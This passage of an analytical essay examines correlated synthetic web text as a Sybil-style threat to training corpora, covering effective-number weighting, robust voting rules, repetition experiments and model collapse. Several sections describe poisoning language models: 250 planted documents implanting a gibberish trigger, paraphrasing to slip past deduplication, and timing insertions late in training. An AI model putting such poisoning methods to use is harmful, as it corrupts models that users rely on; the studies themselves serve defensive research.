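For 1,000 documents with a correlation ρ of 0.1, the effective number is 1,000/100.9, or about 10. The first 20 documents alone have an effective number of about seven, and adding more never raises it above 1/ρ.

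*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applies the formula, which it credits to the statistician Leslie Kish, to language models that act as judges. Nine models from seven families decided how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one followed from the other. For each of 1,000 pairs, Kohli counted a model as wrong if it disagreed with the majority of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth 2.2 independent judges. Their majority was right 72% of the time, against about 94% for a simulated panel with the same error rates but independent mistakes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. People's answers are also correlated, partly because some questions mislead nearly everyone, but less than the models' are. Kohli estimated that ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones on this and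 two similar tests.

Better models may share more of their remaining mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better of two answers more than 90% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, although the models come from different companies, and the effective number of independent judges among the three was only 1.4. For ten judges built from weaker open models, it was 3.5. The effective number does not measure accuracy. Hossain and colleagues found that the majority was wrong less often among the three strong models than in a mixed panel of 11 with a much higher effective number.

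These experiments measured errors in judgement, and the correlation between web pages could be higher or lower. The formula still shows why a register of voters can't solve the problem of the 300 people who each publish one page drafted by the same model. At a correlation of 0.39, their 300 pages are worth fewer than three independent ones, and at 0.1, just under ten. The correlation would fall if people edited their pages and did research, and rise if they all copied the same prompt.

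Text by people is correlated too. Hundreds of newspapers may print versions of one agency report, and thousands of hobby sites may repeat a mistake from the same encyclopedia article. Conversely, one publisher may employ 50 reporters who investigate independently. If the aim is to weigh evidence, counting owners is wrong in both cases, because it treats the newspapers as many sources and the reporters as one.

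### Means, medians and limits on each voter

When people vote with numbers, such as scores for a website's reliability, a curator has to combine the scores. The mean is easy to manipulate. If ten people give a score of 5 and an eleventh gives 1,000, the mean is about 95. The median, or middle score, is still 5, which is why it is a standard tool for data that may include false entries.

A few extra votes can still move the median a long way when voters are closely split. If 50 people give 0 and 51 give 10, the median is 10, but two more votes for 0 bring it down to 0. The median also offers no protection where honest voters are scarce. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) points out that on a large platform, an item may have no scores from honest voters, so a single malicious voter can set its median to anything.

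They therefore ask for what they call Lipschitz resilience: removing one voter should change no score by more than a fixed amount L, so that F malicious voters can move a score by at most F × L. Neither the mean nor the median meets this condition. Their quadratically regularised median does. It is the value z that minimises

z²/(2L) + the sum of |z − score| over all voters

Each voter pulls z towards their own score with the same force, however extreme the score, while the first term pulls z back towards zero. With L = 0.5, a lone voter who gives a score of 10 moves the result from 0 to only 0.5, and it takes 20 such voters to bring it to 10. The pull towards zero matters less as more people vote, and the result approaches the ordinary median.

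For cases where an average is more useful, Allouah and colleagues designed a robust mean. It starts from a regularised median, moves any score beyond a certain distance from that median back to that distance, and averages the results. The distance grows with the number of voters. If L is 0.5 and honest scores lie between −10 and 10, the method gives the ordinary mean once 160 people have voted.

Zero is the default here, as the status quo is in a supermajority vote. Shahaf and colleagues also needed a default to protect a median. They found no way to make a vote on a new number safe, because even one fake can shift the median and nobody can tell in which direction. They did propose a rule for votes to change an existing number, such as an interest rate. If the median is above the current value, the rule discards the highest votes, up to the suspected share of fakes, and takes the median again.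 It adopts the new median only if that is still above the current value. For a proposed cut, it discards the lowest votes and applies the same test in reverse.

Limiting each voter's influence does not limit an operator with many identities. With L = 0.5, an operator with 20 accounts can do everything that 20 honest voters can. If a curator applied the limit to domains, the AutoBait network would have more than 200 times the influence of one site. Douceur's result that, without a central authority, one party can nearly always pose as many therefore applies to these methods as much as to majority voting.

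### How training differs from an election

A training corpus has no status quo. A curator could invent one, for example by treating what models learned from older text as the default and requiring strong support to depart from it. That would hold back planted claims, but also true news, which often appears on only a few pages at first.

Training also reproduces proportions instead of choosing a winner, so sampling an answer from the model is like drawing one ballot at random from the box, and each extra ballot has a small effect. A supermajority rule with the right threshold prevents fake ballots from forcing an unwanted change as long as they stay below the expected share. In a corpus, however, synthetic documents that make up 10% of the total can move a probability by up to 10 percentage points.

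Whether publishing extra pages is profitable depends on the topic and the price of text. Suppose a publisher would pay $10,000 to change a model's answer to one question from never favourable to always favourable, and proportionally less for a smaller change. If 100 human documents discuss the question and all are unfavourable, one extra page raises the probability of a favourable answer by about one percentage point, which is worth $99 to the publisher. At $100 a page, the publisher has no reason to start. At $2.25 a page, each further page is profitable until the publisher has added about 567, which would make up 85% of the text on the question. At that price, the first page would be unprofitable only if there were more than about 4,400 human documents. This example assumes that curation keeps every page, but it shows how cheaper writing can expose obscure subjects while leaving popular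 ones fairly safe.

A median would be a poor replacement for the proportional tally. In the earlier example with 1,000 human documents, adding 538 synthetic ones raised the probability that a sentence ends with "unsafe" from 40% to 61%. If each document voted 0 for "safe" and 1 for "unsafe", the median would jump from 0 to 1. Even without an attack, the median would leave out the 400 people who wrote "unsafe", whose share a language model is supposed to reproduce.

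The effective number fits training better because a curator can use it as a weight. Suppose the synthetic documents have a correlation of 0.1 across many such sentences, and the human ones are independent. The 538 synthetic documents then count as about ten independent ones, and weighting them accordingly would lower the probability of "unsafe" from 61% to just under 41%. The curator would not need to know who owned the sites, but would have to work out which documents belong together and how strongly they are correlated. The discount suits questions of fact better than questions of style. Thousands of weather reports may be nearly interchangeable as evidence, but a model meant to predict ordinary text still has to learn that weather reports are common.

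## Experiments on whether models count repetition as agreement

The calculation of α assumes that a language model tallies its corpus, so every extra page that makes a claim raises the claim's probability. But models also learn general patterns, such as the rules of arithmetic, and a model that has learned those rules might give little weight to pages that break them, however many there are. A publisher with many pages would then have less influence than its share of the text, and the Sybil comparison would be weaker.

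### Training on contradictory answers

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this with mathematics problems, which have indisputable right answers. Each of the main corpora held 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Every problem appeared twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. In some corpora the wrong solutions contained random errors, and in others they followed a single false rule for each type of problem. Krestnikov trained small models, with 3.5 million to 86 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), from scratch on these corpora.

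Researchers usually measure a preference for the truth by comparing the correct answer with one wrong answer and counting how often the model gives the correct one more probability. This is misleading when errors can take many forms. Suppose there are ten possible errors and the model can't tell which of them will appear. If it merely matches the frequencies in the corpus, it gives 50% to the correct answer and 5% to each error. The correct answer then wins every comparison, even though half the probability is on errors. Krestnikov instead added up the model's probability for every error that the corpus generator could have produced:

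share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(error) over all possible errors)

A model that only matches frequencies scores 50% when there is one wrong solution for each correct one, no matter how many forms the errors can take. The table gives the results for models with 86 million parameters.

| Wrong solutions in the corpus | Score from matching frequencies | Correct answer's share |
|---|---|---|
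| One random error per correct solution | 50% | 59.0% |
| Two random errors | 33.3% | 44.9% |
| Four random errors | 20% | 36.1% |
| One consistent false rule | 50% | 48.8% |

The models discounted random errors only modestly. On the same models, the usual comparison selected the correct answer 87.4% of the time, which suggests a much stronger preference for the truth. With two or four random errors per correct solution, the correct answer still received a larger share of the probability than its frequency, but the errors together held most of the probability. These two results come from a somewhat broader set of problems, on which the figure for a single error was 56.3%. Part of the correct answer's advantage reflects solution length, because a shorter string tends to get more probability. When all the solutions were equally long, the advantage was 7.6 points with two errors and 11.4 with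 four.

The models did not discount the consistent false rule. Across the four model sizes, the correct answer's share ranged from 43.5% to 48.8%. It fell below 50% mainly because the false solutions were slightly shorter. On problems where the solutions were equal in length, it ranged from 46.7% to 49.3%.

Krestnikov withdrew a claim made in the first version of the paper, that models reject errors they cannot predict, because it relied on the misleading measure. Replacing one false rule with two, chosen at random for each problem, raised the correct answer's success rate in one-to-one comparisons from 47% to 79%. The increase came from splitting the errors' probability between two strings, since the correct answer's share of the summed probability hardly changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%.

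Splitting still affects what a chatbot tells its users. Suppose 40 documents give the right answer to a question and 60 give a wrong one. If the wrong documents divide evenly among 12 different errors, each error appears in only five documents, and a model that always gives its most likely answer will be right. If all 60 repeat the same error, the model will be wrong. As in a plurality vote, an operator who publishes one consistent claim on many sites avoids the vote-splitting that occurs when people make independent mistakes. When Krestnikov had the 86-million-parameter models solve new problems, those trained with random errors got 52.8% right and those trained with consistent errors got 35.5%.

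The model favoured the false answer more often when most of the solutions followed the same false rule. It did so on 72% of problems when 60% of the solutions followed the rule, and on 90% when 80% did.

Models can also fail to discount errors that are not identical. In a further experiment, the last digit of a number in the problem determined which of ten fixed amounts the wrong answer was off by, so a model could learn to predict the error. In models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the correct answer's share fell to between 43% and 45%, compared with 54% to 57% when the errors were random. The lower share may only mean that the models were less sure of the arithmetic. At 474 million parameters, the correct answer still had about 65% of the probability when Krestnikov compared it with the planted error alone, so the lower share does not mean that the models had come to favour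 that error.

The discount is also hard to find in smaller models because they spread probability over answers they have never seen, which lowers the correct answer's share. On the main corpora it appeared only at 86 million parameters, although on a second corpus it appeared from 12 million. The result for consistent rules had one exception, which Krestnikov cannot explain. A rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in a solution left the correct answer with a 55.6% share.

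Web text differs from algebra, and a much larger model has more knowledge to check a claim against. In the test closest to ordinary prose, Krestnikov paired each of 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs with a version in which names were replaced consistently, so that every "France" became "Japan". The models gave the true paragraph a higher probability in 46% to 49% of pairs, about the same as guessing. These results suggest that a network that repeats one claim consistently has influence roughly in proportion to its share of the text, as the tally predicts, while scattered human mistakes have slightly less influence than their share.

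### Named sources and repeated text

Krestnikov's corpora contained no information about who wrote the solutions. Many web pages do name a source, so a model could in principle treat two reports from the same source as one. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested whether 13 open-weight models do this when they read conflicting documents.

The researchers wrote 7,440 pairs of tables about fictional people, places and products. The two tables in a pair differed in one detail, such as a person's profession, and the researchers asked the model which version was right. They attributed each table to an invented source and measured how far this shifted the model's probabilities. Most models favoured government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. The researchers then set one table from a government agency against a conflicting claim from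 social media and strengthened the social media side in three ways. The last column shows the average change, in percentage points, compared with one table from one user.

| Presentation of the social media claim | Copies of the table | Users named | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two users, each with a table | 2 | 2 | 33.90 |
| One user, with the table repeated | 2 | 1 | 30.04 |
| Two users named on one table | 1 | 2 | 6.17 |

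Repeating a table from the same source moved the models' answers by 30 points, compared with six points for attributing a single copy to two sources. If the models had been counting sources, the second source would have had the larger effect. All 13 models switched to the social media claim when its table appeared twice, but kept to the government's version when a single table was attributed to two users. Repetition had a similar effect when the repeated table named no source.

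Telling the models to assess the sources and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original preferences. Schuster and colleagues had more success fine-tuning one small model, Gemma-3-4B, on a small set of examples. They trained it to give the same answers with a repeated table as the original model gave when no table was repeated, and also added an instruction to consider credibility. In conflicts between a government source and a table with no source, the effect of repetition fell 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.55, and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source. The improvement carried over to source types not in the fine-tuning examples.

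These experiments used exact copies, which deduplication would remove from a training corpus. Paraphrases may be at least as persuasive. According to *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (Ross, van der Vegt and Koopman, 2026), an earlier study called GroupQA found that paraphrases of one document changed a model's answer more readily than the same number of different documents. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) reports that the same records also carry different weight depending on how they are split or merged.

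Repetition can decide between competing answers when documents disagree, but it seems to add little when a model already has one clear answer. Ross and colleagues gave four models up to five documents about fictional events, with no conflicting claims, and asked 1,900 questions. Extra copies or paraphrases of one document did not significantly improve the answers. Documents of different kinds, such as a news report and a blog post, improved them by 17% to 47%.

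There is some evidence that models can do better than count copies. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found signs that most of the models it tested are sensitive to at least some kinds of dependence between sources. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, tested newer models and told them exactly how the sources were related. Each problem had six reports about an unknown yes-or-no fact, three from each of two sources, and each report was right 65% of the time. If the three reports from one source agree, they are worth three independent reports when their errors are unrelated, about 1.7 when the correlation is 0.3, and only one when they are copies. (The formula for the effective number gives 3, 1.9 and 1.)

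Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right probabilities when the reports' errors were unrelated. Telling them to count each source only once made their answers wrong by around 20 percentage points, because both followed the instruction and discarded good evidence. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 benefited from the instruction when the reports were copies, which suggests it had been overcounting them. Capable models can therefore discount related reports correctly if told how the reports are related, but the pages in a web crawl don't come with that information.

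All these models had finished training and were given the documents in their prompts. Schuster and colleagues also made their models choose between two fixed answers without reasoning first. The results apply most directly to chatbots that search the web before answering. They don't show how a model learns from repeated pages during training, when the copies may appear weeks apart among billions of other documents.

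### Why the number of documents matters as well as their share

Researchers long assumed that a publisher's influence in training depended only on its share of the corpus, which would make attacks harder as corpora grew. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, mostly studied attackers who controlled 0.1% of the training text, or a billion tokens in every trillion.

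Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, kept the number of planted documents fixed and varied the size of the corpus. The documents were meant to teach models a simple trigger, a phrase after which they would produce gibberish, without otherwise changing their behavior. They trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger models more text, as developers usually do. At every model size, 250 planted documents produced a reliable trigger and 100 did not. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest.

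The result also held for models of 600 million and 2 billion parameters when the researchers halved or doubled the amount of clean text. In fine-tuning, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how many planted examples an attack needed.

On any obscure topic, the influence of planted documents depends on their share of the relevant text. Here they made up only 0.00016% of the training data, a share that would be worthless in an election, but close to 100% of the text containing the trigger phrase, because the phrase hardly occurred elsewhere. Adding billions of tokens on other subjects did not change that second share.

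Real topics fall somewhere between a unique phrase and a subject everyone writes about. If there are 100 other documents on a topic, 250 planted ones make up 71% of the total, but if there are 100,000 others, they make up only 0.25%. A larger corpus protects a topic only if it adds more independent text about that topic, and there may be none to add for an obscure local dispute or a little-known company.

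The planted documents' share of the text cannot fully explain the results, though. The documents dominated the text around the trigger whether there were 100 or 250 of them, but only 250 worked reliably. Models need a certain amount of exposure to learn an association at all, much as some elections need a minimum number of votes to be valid. Once there are enough planted documents, their share of a topic affects which answer the model learns.

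Research on how models recall facts supports this. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, trained eight models on about 5 billion tokens of Wikipedia and counted how many sentences mentioned both parts of a fact, such as an aircraft and its manufacturer. In a multiple-choice test, the models got 26% to 33% of facts right if fewer than 1,024 sentences matched, and 79% to 89% if more did. For one model with 360 million parameters, the researchers' fitted curve is approximately

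chance of a correct answer = 1 − 0.88 / (1 + x)^0.12

where x is the number of matching sentences. The chance rises from 12% with no matches to 34% with ten, 49% with 100 and 62% with 1,000. The curve is only a rough guide, since it falls short of the model's actual accuracy on the most common facts, but it shows how much more the first few mentions add than later ones. The count is also approximate, because a sentence can name an aircraft and a company without saying that one made the other.

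In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in much larger models. They asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics and checked whether the references were real and accurate. On a scale from 0 to 1, reference quality rose by about 0.08 with ten times as many published works on a topic, and by about 0.22 with ten times as many parameters among Meta's Llama models. Topic frequency and model size together explained 60% of the variation across 16 models, although the number of published works is only a proxy for what was in the training data.

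Both studies found that larger models do better on rare facts, so the quorum probably falls as models grow. This may help explain why Souly and colleagues' largest models needed no more planted documents than the smallest, despite training on over 20 times as much clean text. It also means that a model able to learn an obscure fact from a few pages can learn a falsehood from equally few. The quorum may fall abruptly. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) describes thresholds at which the amount a model learns jumps as the model grows or as relevant text makes up more of the mix.

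The size of the corpus can matter as well as the number of documents. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted the same book passages, biographies and test questions into corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, repeating some of them up to 256 times. At the same number of repetitions, models with 8 billion parameters memorised less of the inserted text when trained on the larger corpus. The two studies may disagree because they measured different things. A trigger is one unusual phrase with one simple effect, whereas a biography contains many details that resemble those in other biographies, so additional text is more likely to interfere with memorising it.

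Timing also matters. Wei and colleagues found that the effect of text inserted only in the first quarter of training had faded by the end, while text inserted in the last quarter had a stronger effect than the same text spread throughout. Souly and colleagues likewise found that continued training on clean text slowly weakened a planted behaviour. Website operators cannot choose when a developer's training run will reach their pages, so adding pages steadily may work better for them than adding one large batch.

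Changing what a model treats as true probably takes more than 250 documents. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that implanting a false fact through fine-tuning typically took between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and that less plausible claims needed more. Pages scattered through a web corpus might have less effect than documents concentrated in fine-tuning. But Zhang and colleagues showed that text planted in the main training data can shift a model's answers without a trigger, even on ordinary questions such as which of two rivers is longer or which brand of printer is better. The shift survived the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. The planted text made up 0.1% of the corpus, and they did not establish how much less would have been enough.

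A claim learned this way may also be hard to correct. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) tested 31 models and found that, in general, the more often a fact appears in training, the more likely a model is to repeat it from memory when the prompt contradicts it. The strength of the effect varied between model families.

Varied wording seems to make a model more likely to believe a false claim. In *Believe It or Not*, belief in one implausible claim fell from 80% to 50% when the model saw 2,000 documents repeatedly instead of 40,000 different ones, for the same total amount of training. Wei and colleagues found that, given enough repetitions, a larger model trained on many paraphrases of a biography was better at supplying details from a name alone than one trained on exact copies. So besides getting an operator's pages past deduplication, paraphrasing makes their content easier for the model to use.

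The figure of 250 applies to a simple behaviour in models of up to 13 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the trigger would survive the training that turns a model into a chatbot. Anthropic, which took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It also says an attacker's main difficulty is getting text into a corpus at all, since anyone who could guarantee that one page was included could make that page longer.

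An operator who needs only a few hundred documents may not need false identities. The operator could publish them all on one website under that site's own name, which would be data poisoning but not a Sybil attack. An operator with no website could try posting comments on other people's sites. Extra identities become useful once a curator limits how much each site can contribute.

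## Theory and experiments on training with model output

In the experiments so far, planted text entered a corpus once, but on the web the process can repeat. A model learns from a crawl, people publish pages written with it, the next crawl collects some of those pages, and another model learns from them. This cycle can cause model collapse, in which models lose rare content and make more errors with each generation. Collapse doesn't require deception or false identities. If machine-written text always did this damage, it would hardly matter how many people had published it, and the comparison with Sybil attacks would miss the main problem.

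### A Gaussian refitted to its own samples

The simplest version of the cycle uses a Gaussian, the bell-shaped curve, which has only a mean and a variance. Take a Gaussian with variance v, draw n samples from it, fit a new Gaussian to them, throw the samples away and draw n more from the new curve. Maximum-likelihood fitting, which corresponds to minimising a language model's loss, sets the new variance to the average squared distance between the samples and their own mean. On average this is slightly too small, because the samples lie closer to their own mean than to the true one. With only two samples, the expected result is half the true variance. In general,

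expected variance after t generations = v × (1 − 1/n)^t

With n = 100, each generation loses 1% of the variance on average, leaving about 37% after 100 generations. With n = 10,000, 100 generations remove only 1% on average. Individual runs vary widely. With n = 100, a typical run ends with about 13% of its variance, while a few runs keep most of it or even gain some.

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) correct the bias by dividing by n − 1 instead of n. This keeps the expected variance at v, but they prove that the variance itself still shrinks to zero with probability 1. Changes in variance multiply across generations, so a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the starting value. Ott's master's thesis, *Context Collapse* (2025), extends such proofs from averages to almost every individual run, and finds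 that collapse occurs unless the data grow fast enough or earlier data remain in use.

Text consists of separate items, and an item that drops out of the corpus can't come back. Suppose one document in a corpus of 1,000 mentions a certain fact, and a model that exactly reproduces the corpus's frequencies writes the next 1,000 documents. The chance that none of them mentions the fact is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. A fact found in ten documents has about a 0.004% chance of vanishing in one generation. Shumailov and colleagues show that over enough generations, every document ends up the same, and that an item's chance of being the one that remains equals its original share of the corpus.

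If an operator wrote 35% of the first corpus, its text would therefore have a 35% chance of eventually filling a later corpus entirely. Fair resampling doesn't favour the operator on average, because its expected share stays at 35% throughout, but repeated resampling eventually leaves text from only one source.

Models often don't sample fairly, though. People can lower a setting called temperature, which makes likely words even more likely. A temperature of T raises the odds of one word against another to the power 1/T. In the earlier example, synthetic documents gave "unsafe" a probability of 61%. If that model wrote the next corpus at a temperature of 0.3, the probability would rise to 82%, and after one more round to 99%. An operator who pushed an answer just past 50% would then see its probability approach 100% without adding more pages.

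### The experiment that made collapse well known

In a study published in *Nature*, Shumailov and colleagues used OPT-125m, a small Meta model with 125 million parameters, and WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They split the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model generate the next 64 tokens for each block, producing an artificial dataset as large as the original. They then trained the next model on that dataset and had it generate another.

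Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss. A model with a perplexity of 34 is about as uncertain as someone choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. Fine-tuning on the real articles cut the model's perplexity on test articles from 115 to 34. When later generations trained only on generated text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. In a second set of runs, each generation also saw a random 10% of the original data and trained for ten passes instead of five, and the models got only slightly worse.

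The decline is clearer in the text the models produced. Given a passage about the builders of English church towers, the first model continued with a muddled but relevant account of church architecture, while the ninth generation listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Shumailov and colleagues suspected that repeated phrases might explain the damage, so they penalised repetition, and perplexity doubled.

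The setup exaggerates some risks and understates others. Each generation started from an already trained model, which should have limited the harm. But the models generated text with beam search, which favors highly probable continuations, so their output lacked rare wordings from the start. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Position* that in a 2023 version of the experiment, perplexity first rose, then fell, and settled at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's, so the models got worse but their errors did not grow without limit.

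In their discussion, Shumailov and colleagues compare language models with content farms and troll farms, which they call "a form of human 'language models'". Google responded to content farms by ranking their articles lower, and the search engine DuckDuckGo removed them. The comparison is close to a Sybil attack, since a farm floods a system that treats each page as a separate recommendation. Shumailov and colleagues are concerned with the scale that automation allows and don't discuss false identities.

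### What happens when old data remain

These models followed the replace regime, in which each generation's text replaces the previous generation's. Text on the web mostly accumulates, because new pages join the old ones. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared the two regimes in theory and in experiments.

Their theory uses linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of d inputs. The first model learns from T real examples whose answers contain random noise of variance v. It then writes new answers for the same inputs, with fresh noise, and the next model learns from those. The error is the expected squared difference between a model's predictions and the true relationship. After k generations,

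error when data are replaced = v × d / (T − d − 1) × k

error when data accumulate = v × d / (T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²)

The sum in the last brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The tenth batch makes up only a tenth of the accumulated data, so its noise shifts the model a tenth as far and adds a hundredth as much to the squared error. The table shows the errors for v = 1, d = 10 and T = 111. In the third column, each model trains only on the previous model's output, but in amounts that match the accumulating corpus. The last column shows the error from training on the same amount of human data.

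| Generations | Replace | Replace, growing corpus | Accumulate | All human data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.155 | 0.009 |
| 100 | 10.00 | 0.52 | 0.163 | 0.0009 |

After 100 generations, only 1% of the accumulated data is human, but the error has risen by less than two-thirds. Training on the same amount of human-written data would have produced about 1/180 of that error. In this setting, accumulating data keeps the error from growing without limit, but the synthetic examples never bring it below the first model's.

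Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a 470-million-token dataset of simple children's stories. Each generation of models produced a new dataset of the same size. The table shows average loss on test stories, where lower is better.

| Model | First generation | Fourth, accumulate | Fourth, replace | Tenth, replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
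| The same at temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2, 12 million | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 | not run |
| Llama 2, 42 million | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 | not run |
| Llama 2, 126 million | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | not run |

A loss of 9.85 means a perplexity of about 19,000, so low temperature is as destructive as the arithmetic for "unsafe" suggests, but only when new text replaces the old. The models trained on accumulated text improved, which the regression formula does not predict. They probably gained from longer training, because their corpus grew while each model still made one pass through it. Corpus size can't explain the whole difference between accumulating and replacing text, because the GPT-2 model's loss still rose to 2.18 when the researchers replaced the data but let the amount grow to match.

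A model's output can lose detail even when the average stays steady. In a further experiment with a model that generates faces, accumulating data slowed the rise in error but did not stop it. The faces still varied in major respects such as gender, but glasses and accessories seemed to disappear. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also mention an earlier image experiment that went wrong despite accumulation, though apparently only when each generation added twice as much synthetic data as had accumulated until then. This suggests that the rate at which synthetic data is added matters.

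### A fixed share of biased text

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a much gloomier result, also with linear regression. They assumed that a fixed share α of the examples is synthetic and that the synthetic answers follow a slightly wrong relationship. Let c² be the average squared gap between the right answers and the synthetic ones, leaving noise aside. In the simplest case, with N examples in total and N much larger than d,

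error ≈ v × d / N + α² × c²

Only the first term falls as the corpus grows. With plenty of data, the model converges to a weighted average of the two relationships, just as a language model converges to a mixture of human and synthetic text. Its error is then α times the gap, which gives a squared error of α²c².

If v = 1, d = 100, c² = 1 and the synthetic share is 10%, the second term is 0.01. The error is 0.02 with 10,000 examples and 0.0101 with a million, compared with 0.0001 for a million human examples. More data of the same mixture cannot bring the error below 0.01.

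Dohmatob and colleagues are right that a synthetic share as small as 1% can cause collapse, but the effect is small until data become very plentiful. In the same example, a 1% share sets a floor of 0.0001, and the first term stays above that until the corpus reaches a million examples, or 10,000 per input. Developers of large models may well have that much text on common subjects, but probably not on obscure ones.

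The formula also implies that synthetic data can help when human data are scarce, even if data of the same quality would do harm when human data are abundant. Suppose the synthetic answers are fairly good, with c² = 0.01, and a developer has 10,000 human examples. Adding 10,000 synthetic ones lowers the error from 0.01 to 0.0075, because the reduction in noise outweighs the bias. If the developer instead has a million human examples and adds a million synthetic ones, the error rises from 0.0001 to about 0.0026.

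In experiments with images of handwritten digits, progress slowed and then stopped as the synthetic share rose, as the theory predicted. The evidence from language models is weaker. Dohmatob and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on short stories mixed with another GPT-2 model's imitations of them. Even moderate amounts of imitation delayed the gains from more training data, but the researchers did not observe the plateau they expected. When trained on imitations alone, deeper models did better with fewer than 10 billion tokens and worse with more than 30 billion. Larger models may therefore fit the errors in synthetic text more closely.

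Giving synthetic examples less weight lowers the error floor but doesn't remove it. Dohmatob and colleagues calculate that, as human data become abundant, the best weight for synthetic examples approaches zero, which amounts to discarding them. Both down-weighting and discarding require the curator to know which examples are synthetic.

### Why the two proofs are compatible

The two groups used nearly the same mathematics and reached conclusions that sound opposed. The difference lies in their assumptions.

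| | Gerstgrasser and colleagues | Dohmatob and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the synthetic data | Models trained on everything accumulated so far | A separate source with its own fixed error |
| Synthetic share | Rises towards 100% | Stays constant |
| Type of error | Random noise, new in each generation | Systematic bias that never averages out |
| What grows | The number of generations | The number of examples |
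| Meaning of "collapse" | Error grows without limit | More data stops reducing the error |

Under the second definition of collapse, the accumulating models in the regression example had collapsed too, because their error levelled off above 0.1 while the corpus grew a hundredfold. Both groups could accept every number in that example and still disagree about whether to call the result collapse.

The web contains both random and systematic errors. Random mistakes by many models partly cancel in a growing archive, but a slant that a popular chatbot repeats in every answer does not, nor does a false claim that one operator repeats on 200 domains. That operator's text is closer to the fixed bias in Dohmatob and colleagues' proof, so keeping the old data would dilute the operator's influence but could not eliminate it.

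### Eight definitions of collapse

Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions of the term. Three are based on rising error, and require a catastrophic rise, any rise, or a rise that continues without limit. The other five are shrinking variance, smaller gains from more data, the loss or blending of whole categories, the loss of rare content, and the appearance of content that the real data could not have produced.

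Researchers can disagree about whether the same result counts as collapse. In 2023, Alemohammad and colleagues trained an image generator on its own output, and its error doubled by the fifth generation and then leveled off. They called this collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded from the same curve that the model had avoided collapse, because its error had stopped rising.

Even in the Gaussian example, whether the curve "collapses" depends on the definition. Shumailov and colleagues proved that the expected squared distance between the original curve and the refitted one grows without limit when the variance estimate divides by n − 1. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute this growth to the mean, which takes a random step in every generation, not to the vanishing variance. With maximum-likelihood fitting, which divides by n, the steps shrink quickly enough that the mean's expected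 squared drift never exceeds v, so the distance stays bounded. The rare values disappear in both cases.

The definitions of collapse also imply very different timescales. In the model where documents resample one another, the expected time until they are all identical is proportional to the number of documents times the entropy of the original distribution. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that, with the amount of text on the public web, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. But a fact that appears only once has about a 37% chance of vanishing in the first generation, however large the corpus is. King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) reports that a single data point from the outside world might be enough to prevent collapse. This finding can apply only to some definitions, because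 one document might stop a model from converging on a single output but can't restore thousands of forgotten facts.

Schaeffer and colleagues give more weight to experiments that resemble real practice, where developers train on ever more data and older data remain available. They discuss a proof by Kazdan and colleagues that error grows without limit when new data replace the old, but not when data accumulate. Kazdan and colleagues also tried a compromise in which all text accumulates but each model trains on only a sample of it. The test loss appeared to level off, though nobody had proved that it must. Schaeffer and colleagues predict that error will not rise catastrophically, but that models will lose an unknown amount of rare content.

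That seems a fair reading of the evidence, though not an independent one, because Schaeffer also worked on *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* and Kazdan on *Position*. They also assume that synthetic text on the web will improve as models improve, which is doubtful for a corpus under attack. A publisher who earns money from page views has little reason to use the best model or to check what it writes.

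### Several models sharing one web

Most of this research studies a single line of models, each trained on the output of the one before. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) notes that few researchers had studied the long-term effects of models training on one another's output. These effects matter to the Sybil comparison because a curator might hope that text from several models would be less harmful than the same amount from one.

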